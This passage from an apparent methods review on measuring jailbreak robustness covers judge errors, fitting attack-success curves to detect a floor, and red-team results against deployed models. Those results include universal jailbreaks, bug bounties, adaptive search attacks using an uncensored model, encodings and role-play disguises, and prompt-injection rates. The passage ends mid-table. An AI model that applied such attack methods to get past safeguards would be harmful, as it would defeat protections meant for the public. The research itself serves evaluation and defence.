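A judge without randomness gives repeatable results, but it also repeats its mistakes. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row removes many false alarms but misses more real successes. If a judge caught a real success 90% of the time, independently on each try, it would catch that success ten times in a row only 35% of the time. The stricter rule also fits an attacker who needs one prompt to work consistently better than one who needs a weapon recipe only once.

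### Successes that judges miss

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared six judges with the majority verdict of three experts, whose labels agreed 95% of the time. One judge missed 74% of the jailbreaks, while a search for refusal phrases wrongly flagged 23% of harmless answers as jailbreaks. The paper recommends choosing a judge with few false alarms, which is sensible for comparing attacks but risky for showing that a defence works, because such a judge may miss more successful attacks.

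A measured attack success rate of 0% is especially hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined judges of agents that handle transactions, argues that such a result puts no bound on the true rate unless people have independently labelled some of the answers. If they have measured the judge's sensitivity, they can calculate a bound. When a judge flags none of 1,000 answers, the true rate is below about 0.3% if the judge is perfect, and below about 1.5% if it catches one success in five.

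In the hand-labelled sample from *Escaping Alignment*, 3 of the 96 answers that both judges had passed as harmless were harmful. Judges pass most answers in tests of this kind, so with a 3% error rate among passed answers, they could miss more successful attacks than they catch.

### Requests that people dispute

Some verdicts have no agreed right answer. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that the rules plainly allowed. A model that answered only the two allowed requests would be behaving correctly but would be scored as having a 20% attack success rate.

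People disagree about harm in systematic ways. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Collins, Sap and Levine collected 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts from 100 people. Raters judged prompts about imminent or tangible harm more harmful, and their education and experience of toxic content helped explain their disagreements. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) reports a survey about seven ambiguous requests. The share of people inclined to refuse ranged from 12.6% for a request related to gaslighting to 72.6% for one related to pornography. For a request related to a cyberattack, 34.7% leaned towards refusing and 42.1% were neutral or unsure.

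Suppose 2% of the requests in a test could come from either a nurse or a poisoner. A defence based only on the text must treat the two people alike. If it answers these requests and the judge counts the answers as successful attacks, the measured success rate can't fall below 2%, however well the defence handles the other requests. If it refuses them, the rate can reach zero, but the nurse gets no help.

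Whether the remaining 2% is a rate floor depends on the operator's policy. If the policy allows the answer, the 2% is a labelling error, like the invalid images in classifier tests. If the policy allows it for the nurse and forbids it for the poisoner, the failures are real, but the operator may be able to reduce them by learning more about the user. An answer that explains the subject without the details needed to cause harm may also be enough for the nurse while being of little use to the poisoner.

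### Separating the residue from real failures

Evaluators can best find disputed requests before the test, by having several people label each request against the written policy. They can then report clear violations and disputed requests separately. The labels will contain some noise, which is why *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), a comparison of six automatic judges, reports "agreement" with human labels instead of correctness.

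To measure false alarms, the evaluator can run the judge on answers people have confirmed are harmless, using as many answers per request as in the real test. To measure misses, people can label a random sample of the answers the judge passed. The judge's verdicts on refusals of legitimate requests need checking too. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that, on deliberately difficult examples, the researchers agreed with 91% of a model judge's verdicts on unsafe answers but only 79% of its verdicts on refusals of harmless requests.

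When the automatic judge flags only a few attacks as successful, people can read all of them. If the number they confirm keeps falling as defence effort grows while the attack success rate the judge reports stays flat, the plateau comes from the judge's errors. Prompt injection is often easier to check, because software can record whether the agent sent the email or made the payment.

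## Telling a floor from slow decay in a fitted curve

A rate floor is the limit that attack success approaches as defence effort grows without bound, but testers can only measure attack success at a few levels of effort. They estimate the limit by fitting a formula to those points and extending the curve. Several formulas often fit about equally well but give different limits, so the choice of formula can determine whether there appears to be a floor before anyone has looked at the data.

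### A line that always ends at zero

Howe and colleagues summarised their attacks with straight lines. They plotted the log-odds of the attack success rate ρ against the logarithm of the attacker's computation κ, and fitted

log₁₀(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a × log₁₀ κ + b.

Raising 10 to the power of each side gives ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b κ^a, and solving for ρ gives

ρ = 10^b κ^a / (1 + 10^b κ^a).

When 10^b κ^a is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the success rate grows as a power law, ρ ≈ 10^b κ^a. When 10^b κ^a is large, the failure rate shrinks as a power law, 1 − ρ ≈ 10^(−b) κ^(−a). If a is above zero, the fitted success rate approaches 100% as the attacker increases κ.

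The same line can describe the defender's side if defence effort d replaces κ and the slope is negative:

A(d) = 10^b d^(−a) / (1 + 10^b d^(−a)).

This rate tends to zero as d grows whenever a is above zero. The line could level off only if a were zero, and then defence effort would make no difference. A tester who fits this line can learn how fast attack success falls but can't find a floor, even if there is one. If the true floor were 1%, the measured base-10 log-odds would flatten out near −2 while the fitted line kept falling.

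Howe and colleagues used the line to compare how attacks scale on models of different sizes, which doesn't require a limit, but they warn that such fits "can be deceiving". On one task, larger Qwen2.5 models seemed to hold up better as the attacker used more compute, yet a line fitted through the slopes suggested the opposite.

### A constant that cannot be zero

Researchers who expect a limit usually fit a power law plus a constant:

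A(d) = c + k × d^(−a).

The curve levels off at c, so c is the floor. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula for the loss of image classifiers has this form, with the constant E in place of c.

A common way of fitting this formula searches over the logarithm of the constant E. Zero has no logarithm, so the fitted constant is always above zero. Bartoldson and colleagues searched this way, starting from values of E between about 0.37 and 2.7, though the search can move from there to values very close to zero. When they refitted the formula to a wider set of training runs, which added small networks trained on very large datasets, E moved only from 0.48 to 0.49. The estimate is therefore fairly stable if the formula is right, but the refit doesn't test the formula, because both fits assumed it.

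*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of how AI agents improve with more training data, fits the same formula but allows the constant to be zero or negative. It tries 400 values of the constant between −0.5 and 1.0 and finds the best k and a for each. An attack success rate can't be negative, but the same search would still be useful for attacks, because a best constant at or below zero would show that the points don't require a floor.

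Readers often can't tell which method a paper used. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, found that over half of the papers it analysed gave little or no information about how they fitted their curves. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) says that several formulas are likely to fit its data reasonably well, and that ease of interpretation matters in choosing one. That is a reasonable basis for choosing a formula to summarise the data, but not for deciding what value the curve approaches in the limit.

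### Two curves and 500 prompts

Suppose one defence follows a curve F with a floor of 1%, and another follows a curve P with no floor:

F(d) = 0.01 + 0.19 × d^(−0.5)

P(d) = 0.2 × d^(−0.4)

| Defence effort d | F | P | Expected successes in 500 prompts, F | Expected successes in 500 prompts, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 7.0% | 8.0% | 35 | 40 |
| 100 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 14.5 | 15.8 |
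| 1,000 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.19% | 0.50% | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.06% | 0.20% | 5.3 | 1.0 |

A tester who stops at d = 1,000 and uses 500 prompts per point has almost no chance of telling the curves apart. The standard error of the measured rate is about 1.1 percentage points at d = 10, 0.75 at d = 100 and 0.56 at d = 1,000. The gaps between the curves are 0.95, 0.27 and 0.34 points, all smaller than one standard error. If F were true, the results of all four tests would typically be only about 1.8 times as likely under F as under P.

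With data like these, the conclusion depends on which formula the tester fits. A straight line in log-odds, fitted to the first four values of F, predicts a rate of 0.16% at d = 100,000, where the true rate is 1.06%. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the data came from P and the tester fitted a power law plus a constant, the best-fitting constant would be positive by chance in about half of such experiments and above 1% in roughly one in five.

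More prompts make it easier to tell P from F, but more defence effort helps far more. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting P and wants an 80% chance of detecting F if it is true needs about 9,000 prompts at d = 1,000, about 1,100 at d = 10,000, and about 400 at d = 100,000. At d = 100,000, the tester rejects P if three or more of the 400 attacks succeed, which would happen about 5% of the time under P and about 80% of the time under F.

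The 9,000 prompts at d = 1,000 rule out P, but a power law with an exponent of about 0.36 instead of 0.4 would still fit all four points acceptably. The 400 prompts at d = 100,000 would usually rule out both curves.

P and F also differ in how much effort it takes to lower the attack success rate. Under P, halving the rate always takes about 5.7 times as much effort. Under F, reaching 2% takes d = 361, reaching 1.1% takes 100 times as much, and no amount of effort reaches 1%. A developer who keeps cutting the rate by the same proportion, and finds that each cut multiplies the required effort by more than the last, has some evidence of a floor.

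### Fitting both formulas

A tester can avoid most of these mistakes by writing down both hypotheses before the tests. They fit the same formula, c + k × d^(−a), with c = 0 if there is no floor. Adding a constant to the log-odds line gives a similar pair.

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed Howe and colleagues' data to measure how much adversarial training models of different sizes needed to bring an attack's success rate under 10%. Canale registered the analysis and the decision rule before examining any outcome. For a run that never reached the target, the analysis would record only that the required amount of training was more than the run had used. Treating such a run as proof that no amount of training could be enough would mean assuming a floor.

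The tester then fits both versions and compares them. Researchers often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges a formula for every extra parameter:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln n − 2 × ln(likelihood of the best fit),

where n is the number of observations and the lower score wins. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* used it to choose a formula with one power-law term over a formula with two.

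BIC is a weak guide to floors when data are scarce. Suppose the tests up to d = 1,000 give exactly the numbers of successes that F predicts. Adding the constant c then improves the likelihood part of the score by about 1.1, but the penalty for the extra parameter is 1.4 if n counts the four tests and 7.6 if it counts the 2,000 prompts. BIC therefore favors the formula without a floor, although the data came from the curve with one. It would favor the same formula if the data came from P, so with this much data it cannot show whether there is a floor.

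### An interval for the constant

A confidence interval for c is more useful, because it shows how large or small the floor could be. One way to get it is to fix c at each possible value, find the best k and a for that value, and keep every c for which the data remain reasonably likely. For the four tests above, the best-fitting value of c is 1% and the 95% interval runs from zero to about 2.6%, so the tests are consistent with both no floor and a fairly large one.

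The interval is wide because a larger exponent can offset a higher floor. A floor of zero with an exponent of 0.4, a floor of 1% with 0.5, and a floor of 2% with about 0.6 all pass close to the same four points. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found the same problem in forecasts of how language models improve with training. On synthetic data, they compared two power laws plus constants, both with fitting errors within 1% of the best possible. At 300 times the range of the data, the two curves' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. On four published sets of real training runs, the fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard method's fit differed by factors of 14 to 146.

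Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the range of predictions from all near-best fits instead of a single curve. Their algorithm splits the space of possible parameters into boxes, discards each box that can't contain a good fit, and keeps splitting the rest until it can prove limits on the prediction. For a formula with three parameters, such as c + k × d^(−a), each limit took under a minute to compute, so an evaluator could do this routinely for attack success rates. The five-parameter formulas used for real training runs needed too much computation, so they used a search that could miss the most extreme fits. The true ranges are therefore at least as wide as the ones they found.

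Published intervals are often too narrow. Mlodozeniec and Frei report that a 2024 reanalysis by Besiroglu and colleagues found implausibly narrow intervals in a famous scaling study of language models, because the fitting program had stopped too early. With few data points, intervals can be too narrow even when the program works correctly. Canale simulated the registered design and found that intervals using the usual 95% cutoff contained the true value only 90% to 92% of the time. A stricter cutoff, meant for small samples, raised this to 93% to 96%.

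Changing the cutoff does not correct for fitting the wrong formula. As *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016) points out about scaling exponents, a confidence interval can be expected to contain the true value only if the underlying model holds. An interval for c that excludes zero shows that a simple power law fits badly, but the attack success rate may still be falling towards zero along some other curve.

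### Forecasts and fitting ranges

Predicting held-out data is a stricter test of a formula than matching the points used to fit it. The tester fits both versions to the lower effort levels, records what each predicts for the highest level, and then measures attack success there. In the example, the two fits look nearly identical up to d = 1,000, but their predictions for d = 100,000 differ by a factor of five.

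Canale ran a check of this kind on the spam task. The computation needed to bring attack success under 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size. Canale refitted the curve without the largest model, and the 95% prediction interval for that model contained the computation used in both its runs. When Canale left out each size in turn, the exponent ranged from 0.55 to 0.66. These results support the formula over the sizes tested, up to 2.6 billion parameters. They provide little evidence about a floor on attack success, because the target was 10% and any floor below that would not have mattered.

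Changing the fitted range is another easy check. If the constant or the exponent drifts as the tester drops the lowest effort levels, the formula is wrong somewhere, and the estimate from the highest levels is usually the better guide to the limit. Canale also measured how much computation it takes to train the Qwen2.5 models to give false answers no more than 10% of the time. Across all sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the computation needed barely changed with model size, with a fitted exponent of −0.05. Fitting only the models from 3 billion parameters up gave 0.18, and only those from 7 billion up gave 0.63. If the later trend continued, a forecast from the full range would greatly underestimate the computation needed for larger models.

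### An upper limit, but never exactly zero

Test data can set an upper limit on the floor without a fitted formula. A defender can always keep the best version built so far, so more effort need not raise the attack success rate, and the floor can't be higher than the true rate at the highest effort tested. If 8 of 500 attacks succeed at d = 1,000, the true rate there is probably below about 3%, and so is the floor. If none of 3,000 attacks succeeds, the 3/n rule lowers the limit to 0.1%.

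The upper bound on the floor never reaches zero, because even with a floor of one in a million, all 3,000 attacks would nearly always fail. More tests can lower the bound as far as the tester's resources allow, which is usually all a defender needs.

There is no matching lower limit. A rate of 1% at d = 100,000, however precisely measured, doesn't rule out a fall to 0.1% at d = 10¹⁵. Evidence for a floor therefore needs both a flat curve and a reason why the remaining attacks can't be fixed.

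Medical statisticians face almost the same problem when they estimate how many patients a treatment has cured. Some patients will relapse and others never will, so the share who have not relapsed by time t is

S(t) = p + (1 − p) × S₀(t),

where p is the cured share and S₀ is the curve for everyone else. To apply this to attacks, let t be defence effort, and let a "relapse" be the moment when the defence fixes a request. S is then the share of requests that still break, and p is the share that no amount of effort will fix. The analogy requires that a fixed request stays fixed.

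A plateau in such a curve measures p reliably only if the study lasts longer than the slowest relapse. Otherwise, as *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) notes, a patient who would have relapsed after the study ended looks the same as a cured one. *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (2018) explains that the data alone then can't identify p, so the statistician has to add assumptions about the curve beyond the last observation. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) adds that judging by eye whether a plateau is long enough can lead people to overestimate the cured share.

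For curve F, a test that ends at d = 1,000 stops too early. At that point 1.6% of requests still break, but the defence will eventually fix 0.6 points of that. The rate comes within 0.1 points of the floor only at about d = 36,000. For curve P, fixes continue forever, so no finite test is long enough.

Formal tests of whether a study was long enough have their own problems. A well-known test by Maller and Zhou uses the time between the last relapse and the end of the study. In simulations, *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) found that this test made errors significantly more often than its stated rate. Results also depend on the default hypothesis, which in some tests is that the study was too short and in others that it was long enough. A small study rarely has enough data to overturn either default, so it will usually pass a test that assumes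 it was long enough. A test for a floor should therefore use "the rate is still falling" as its default.

*A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) recommends that statisticians first ask doctors whether a cure is plausible for the disease, and only then look for a plateau and a falling relapse rate before it. A tester of language models could likewise ask which requests might be impossible to fix and why. Requests that a nurse and a poisoner would word identically are plausible candidates if the defence has only the text to go on, but a string of odd characters that the developer has not yet trained against is a poor candidate.

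Whether a curve levels off above zero or keeps falling can remain unresolved for decades, as it has for the information in language. Each new character in a long text adds some information, and the amount shrinks as the reader sees more of the preceding text, either levelling off at a positive value or falling to zero. According to *Excess entropy in natural language* (Dębowski, 2011), the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg redrew a graph by Claude Shannon on logarithmic axes in 1990 and saw about a dozen points on a nearly straight line. Hilberg conjectured that the information in n characters grows roughly as √n, so the amount per character would fall towards zero. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) still describes the question as open, and its measurements are compatible with another formula, a power of the logarithm.

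### Mixtures of easy and hard requests

Even without a floor, a curve flattens if some requests are harder to fix than others. Suppose attack success on each group of requests falls as its own power law, so that

A(d) = w₁ d^(−a₁) + w₂ d^(−a₂) + ...

On logarithmic axes, the slope of A is the average of the groups' slopes, weighted by each group's share of the attacks that still succeed. As effort grows, the groups whose success rates fall most slowly make up more of those attacks, so the average slope moves towards theirs and the curve flattens. Canale proves, for mixtures of growing costs, that the slope changes at a rate equal to the variance of the exponents under these weights. The same algebra holds for falling success rates. A variance can't be negative, so a mixture of power laws never steepens.

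Take a mixture M in which nine tenths of the initial successes are easy to fix and one tenth are hard:

M(d) = 0.18 × d^(−0.5) + 0.02 × d^(−0.1).

At d = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, M gives 20.0%, 7.3%, 3.1% and 1.6%, which is almost identical to F. At d = 100,000, M gives 0.69% and F gives 1.06%, and telling those apart would take about 4,500 prompts. M has no floor, but it is still at 0.2% at d = 10¹⁰. A floor is the special case in which the hardest group has an exponent of exactly zero, so you can't tell from the bend in the curve whether that exponent is zero or just small.

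Fitting each kind of request separately makes it easier to tell a floor from slow decay. If the success rate for the hardest kind is still falling between d = 1,000 and d = 100,000, the plateau in the overall rate is slow decay so far. When only a few attacks still succeed, the tester can also read those requests and check whether they have anything in common.

### Points near zero

The data points that matter most for detecting a floor have the fewest successes. A count of 100 successes is uncertain by about 10%, and a count of 6 by about 40%. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms by ordinary least squares gives both the same weight, so one lucky attack at the highest effort level can shift the whole fitted line.

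A test with no successes causes a worse problem, because zero has no logarithm and some testers leave the point out. With 500 prompts, the smallest rate such a tester can record is 1 in 500, or 0.2%. At d = 1,000,000, curve P has a rate of 0.08%, and two thirds of tests would find no successes. The remaining tests would average 0.24%. A tester who dropped the zeros would see a floor just above 0.2% that comes entirely from the size of the test. Fitting the counts directly with the binomial distribution avoids this because the fit can include counts of zero.

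A judge's false alarms also raise the fitted constant c, and they don't shrink as the defence improves. Unless the tester subtracts them before fitting the curve, c will include the judge's errors as well as any real floor.

### Attacks that stand still

Training a defence against an attack that never changes can hide a floor. Howe and colleagues noticed that an attack of fixed strength soon almost never succeeded against their models, so they raised the training attack from 8 search steps to 64 over the course of training. A curve fitted to the fixed attack's success rate would have shown no floor, mainly because the attack was too weak to test how robust the models were.

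To measure A at a fixed budget, the tester should give the attacker the same amount of computation at every level of d but let the attacker adapt to each version of the defence.

### When the regime changes

A floor in a fitted curve may be specific to the defence method behind the data. Canale's reanalysis gives a clear example from Howe and colleagues, who trained one set of models against strings of random tokens and another against the stronger GCG attack. In the models trained on random strings, GCG's success rate never fell below 15% to 35%, depending on the task. Someone who had seen only those models could have reported a floor. Training against GCG itself brought the rate under 10% in every run on the spam task. The 2024 record for image classifiers likewise beat a forecast fitted to an earlier method.

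Running out of data can also make a curve flatten. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) forecast that a model trained on 12.8 billion samples would reach 82% accuracy on a standard image test, but it reached only 80.3%. The dataset held 1.4 billion different samples, so the model saw each about nine times, and the paper suggests that this repetition held it back. The formula came from runs with little repetition, and it stopped applying when the fresh data ran out. A defender who trains repeatedly on the same collection of attacks could reach a similar plateau, and adding new attacks to the training data might end it.

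Some apparent changes in a curve are only noise. In Canale's study, the number of training examples needed to stop models echoing a user's opinions rose sharply at the largest size, 72 billion parameters, but that size had only one run. Canale added two more runs there, and both needed about as many examples as models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. For models of 7 billion parameters and more, the exponent for the computation needed then fell from 1.22 to 0.93. It is therefore worth repeating the run at the highest effort level before fitting a new curve to the result.

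If the method did change, the tester should fit the data from before and after the change separately, even though each fit then has fewer points. Canale had this problem on the spam task, where the number of training rounds fell from 60 for the smallest model to 5 for the largest. Only the four smallest models had the same number of rounds. Fitting those alone gave an exponent of 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the change in rounds had distorted the estimate of 0.60.

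## Tests of deployed systems

Fitting a curve to attack success rates requires a defence that grows in known steps and an attacker with a fixed budget. Companies that sell language models change the model and its filters together, and attackers keep changing their methods, so it is hard to fit a curve to results from released products. But these results describe the systems people use, and some of the attackers are very skilled.

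### Ten minutes, then seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks companies' models with their cooperation and helps fix the weaknesses it finds. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on two years of tests. By then, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. The forbidden information obtained with these jailbreaks was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given.

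The effort required had increased, though. The institute timed how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The expert needed 10 minutes and an already public attack for the earlier system, but over seven hours and a new attack for the later one. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well. An attacker with one hour would therefore beat only the earlier system, while an attacker with a full day would beat both. The 1/d system, which has no floor, behaves in the same way.

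Two measurements are too few to show that the trend continues, and Davies (2025) calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work. The gain was also narrow. One model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Jailbreak times for the latest models from different companies ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Defenders had made much less progress against attackers who can alter a model's weights directly.

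More capable models were only slightly more robust to attack. The institute tested models with attacks from a contest it ran with Gray Swan. Scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies credits the improvement to companies' investment, for example in separate classifiers that flag harmful conversations.

This seems to conflict with Panfilov and colleagues, who found that attacks fail more often as the target's exam score rises further above the attacker's. Both results can hold. They compared attackers of different ability and left the most heavily safety-trained models out of their forecast. In the contest, people attacked models from companies that had spent very different amounts on defence. I would therefore not rely on Panfilov and colleagues' forecast that success tends to zero as models improve, unless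 spending on defence keeps pace.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program can do part of the search, hours of expert time no longer measure an attacker's total effort. In October the institute reported that filtering training data was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it. O'Brien and colleagues' tests on language models also left open whether further training could undo the effect of filtering.

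### Claude Fable 5 before its launch

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers one model in two forms. Mythos 5 is available to a few vetted partners, while Fable 5 is generally available and has extra classifiers that look for requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. On most interfaces, flagged requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to be perfect, but expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

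Several groups attacked the safeguards against hacking before the June 2026 launch. Most outside testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with nearly the same safeguards.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks for single tasks |
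| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days adapting one strategy, about five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking | A browser exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | None |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks |

The public bounty is the largest test in the table. If each hour of effort had the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, then 1,000 hours without one would mean, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes more than about 330 hours on average. This applies only to attackers under the bounty's rules, which ruled out automated attacks through an API and prevented participants from rewinding a conversation after a block. Participants also averaged one attempt every 36 seconds, so many attempts were probably quick variations on one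 idea. The public bounty tested Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5, and the private bounty that did use Fable 5 was short and drew far fewer attempts.

Within hours, the institute's experts got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, but when the model launched they had not reliably gotten it to complete long tasks. They warned against using the time they took as a measure of its robustness, because they were adapting their methods to a new kind of test on a short schedule. Another outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on harmful single questions, and none worked. The difference between these results illustrates how little testing with old attacks can reveal about a model's resistance to an attacker who adapts.

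Anthropic's automated attacker completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8 with their ordinary safeguards, compared with 5% on Fable 5. Anthropic doubts that the 5% reflects a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. If so, part of the 5% is a measurement floor, which removing those tasks would lower without any change to the defence.

### The dispute after the launch

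Claims of a jailbreak came within days. *Fable 5 Pwned*, a blog post from June 2026, reports that Pliny the Liberator had posted a classifier bypass on X and that several security outlets had confirmed the screenshots. Anthropic had not publicly responded when the blog post appeared. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an export-control directive. F5 (2026), a security company, describes this as a government trying to switch off a commercial model over a jailbreak. The government later lifted the restrictions (Center for AI Safety, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*).

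Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Opus 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic reserves that label for a universal jailbreak that is easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that adds a lot to what the attacker could already do. A technique that worked on every task but took an expert a week to apply might not qualify.

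These claims are mostly compatible. Screenshots can show that some forbidden answers got past the classifiers, which the UK institute had already achieved, but they can't show that one technique works across most tasks, which was the bounty's goal. Anthropic's statement is weaker evidence than an outside result would be, because the company wrote the definition and judged the cases.

In July an outside group, FAR.AI, ran the same attacks on four models and called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the researchers found none for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost over $14,000. For Grok 4.5, they found universal jailbreaks in every domain for $58. FAR.AI held some attacks back, and its headline figures are for attackers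 who put in little effort. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

### Nearly eight thousand harmful requests

Universal jailbreaks are the worst case. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) instead measured how often automated attacks get harmful answers to individual requests. The attacks used 7,826 requests in ten categories, including fraud and child safety, and targeted Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the later Fable 5.1 through their ordinary API.

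In the strongest attack, an open model with its refusals removed wrote several versions of a prompt, read the replies and refined the most promising versions for up to three rounds. A less intensive attack reworded each request once in a persuasive frame. Other attacks used fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play templates. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four agreed.

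| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Search and rewording combined, four of five judges | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| The same, any one judge | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| The same, all five judges | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

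Fixed disguises rarely work any more. Franco made about 47,000 attempts with them on each of two models, and the judges confirmed 80 successes against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. Adaptive search still works on between one in 20 and one in 11 requests. The judges saw only answers that a first automatic scorer had flagged, which probably lowered the measured rates. Nobody has checked the verdicts by hand on a large scale.

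The choice of judging rule matters about as much as the choice of model. On the same answers, Opus 4.8's combined rate is 10.39% if one judge is enough to count a success and 1.37% if all five must agree. Some confirmed successes are also debatable. In one, the model refused to help with emotional abuse and then listed manipulation tactics as things to recognise. Franco counts this as a jailbreak because the user still gets the substance of what they asked for. A person trying to leave an abusive partner would want the same list, so this looks to me like one of the disputed cases that can keep a measured rate above zero.

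Fable 5 did best partly because it left 44% of the attempts unanswered. Among attempts that got a reply, adaptive search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage under search came from declining to engage. Declining is still a real defence if the model answers legitimate requests, but this study did not test whether it does. The advantage was largest where Anthropic had added classifiers. On cybersecurity requests, search succeeded 11.4% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.6% against Fable 5.

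Franco also found that successes came early, with about half of those against Fable 5 in the first of the three rounds. Franco concludes that further rounds add little, but three rounds is a short range for that conclusion. Best-of-N attacks also gain the most new successes per attempt at the start, yet they were still breaking new requests after thousands of attempts.

The combined rate tripled from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. But Franco had switched to a newer attacking model in between, so some of the increase may come from a better attacker, and Franco treats only the direction as reliable. A stronger attacker can't explain all the changes, because the success rate of adaptive search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

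### Plain requests

Anthropic's own tests also show that Fable 5.1 is slightly less robust to single harmful requests. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports undesirable responses to such requests "somewhat more often" than from recent Claude models. But resistance to prompt injection improved, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the card on the forum LessWrong.

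The single requests in these tests use no jailbreak at all. They cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, and the results for five models, in order of release, look like a plateau:

| Model | Harmful answers, no developer instructions | Harmful answers on claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, no developer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.3% | 1.7% | 0.40% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.35% |
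| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% | 0.09% |

The rate without developer instructions rose slightly, even though the models became much more capable. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's result mainly to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that gave more detail than harm reduction required, though people disagree about how much detail that is. A standing instruction on claude.ai, the company's consumer site, more than halved the rate for four of the five models, so 3% is not the lowest rate these models can reach. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also refused fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.8 did. A nearly flat rate like this can result from a company's deliberate choice to answer a few doubtful questions rather than refuse many harmless ones.

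### Prompt injection, by number of attempts

The prompt injection success rates that Anthropic reports for its own models have mostly fallen. In July 2026 it published results on a new collection of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which Gray Swan and several partners had built from a public contest. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of at least one success against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 2.6% against Mythos 5. The rate for OpenAI's models barely changed, at 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others as their companies sell them.

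A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time. The measured rate was 20.0%, which suggests that, as in the repeated-sampling studies, a few scenarios account for much of the risk.

In both the June and July cards, Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", because a model may resist familiar patterns and still fall to a new one. The 2.0% is therefore a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve with the same 15 attempts. To get closer to that attacker, Anthropic also uses Gray Swan's automated attacker, with 200 attempts per scenario, and attacks by professional red-teamers in a browser, with 10 attempts per scenario. These are the results without extra safeguards, for models that could reason at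 length:

| Model | Coding: attempts, scenarios broken | Graphical interface: attempts, scenarios broken | Browser: attempts, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
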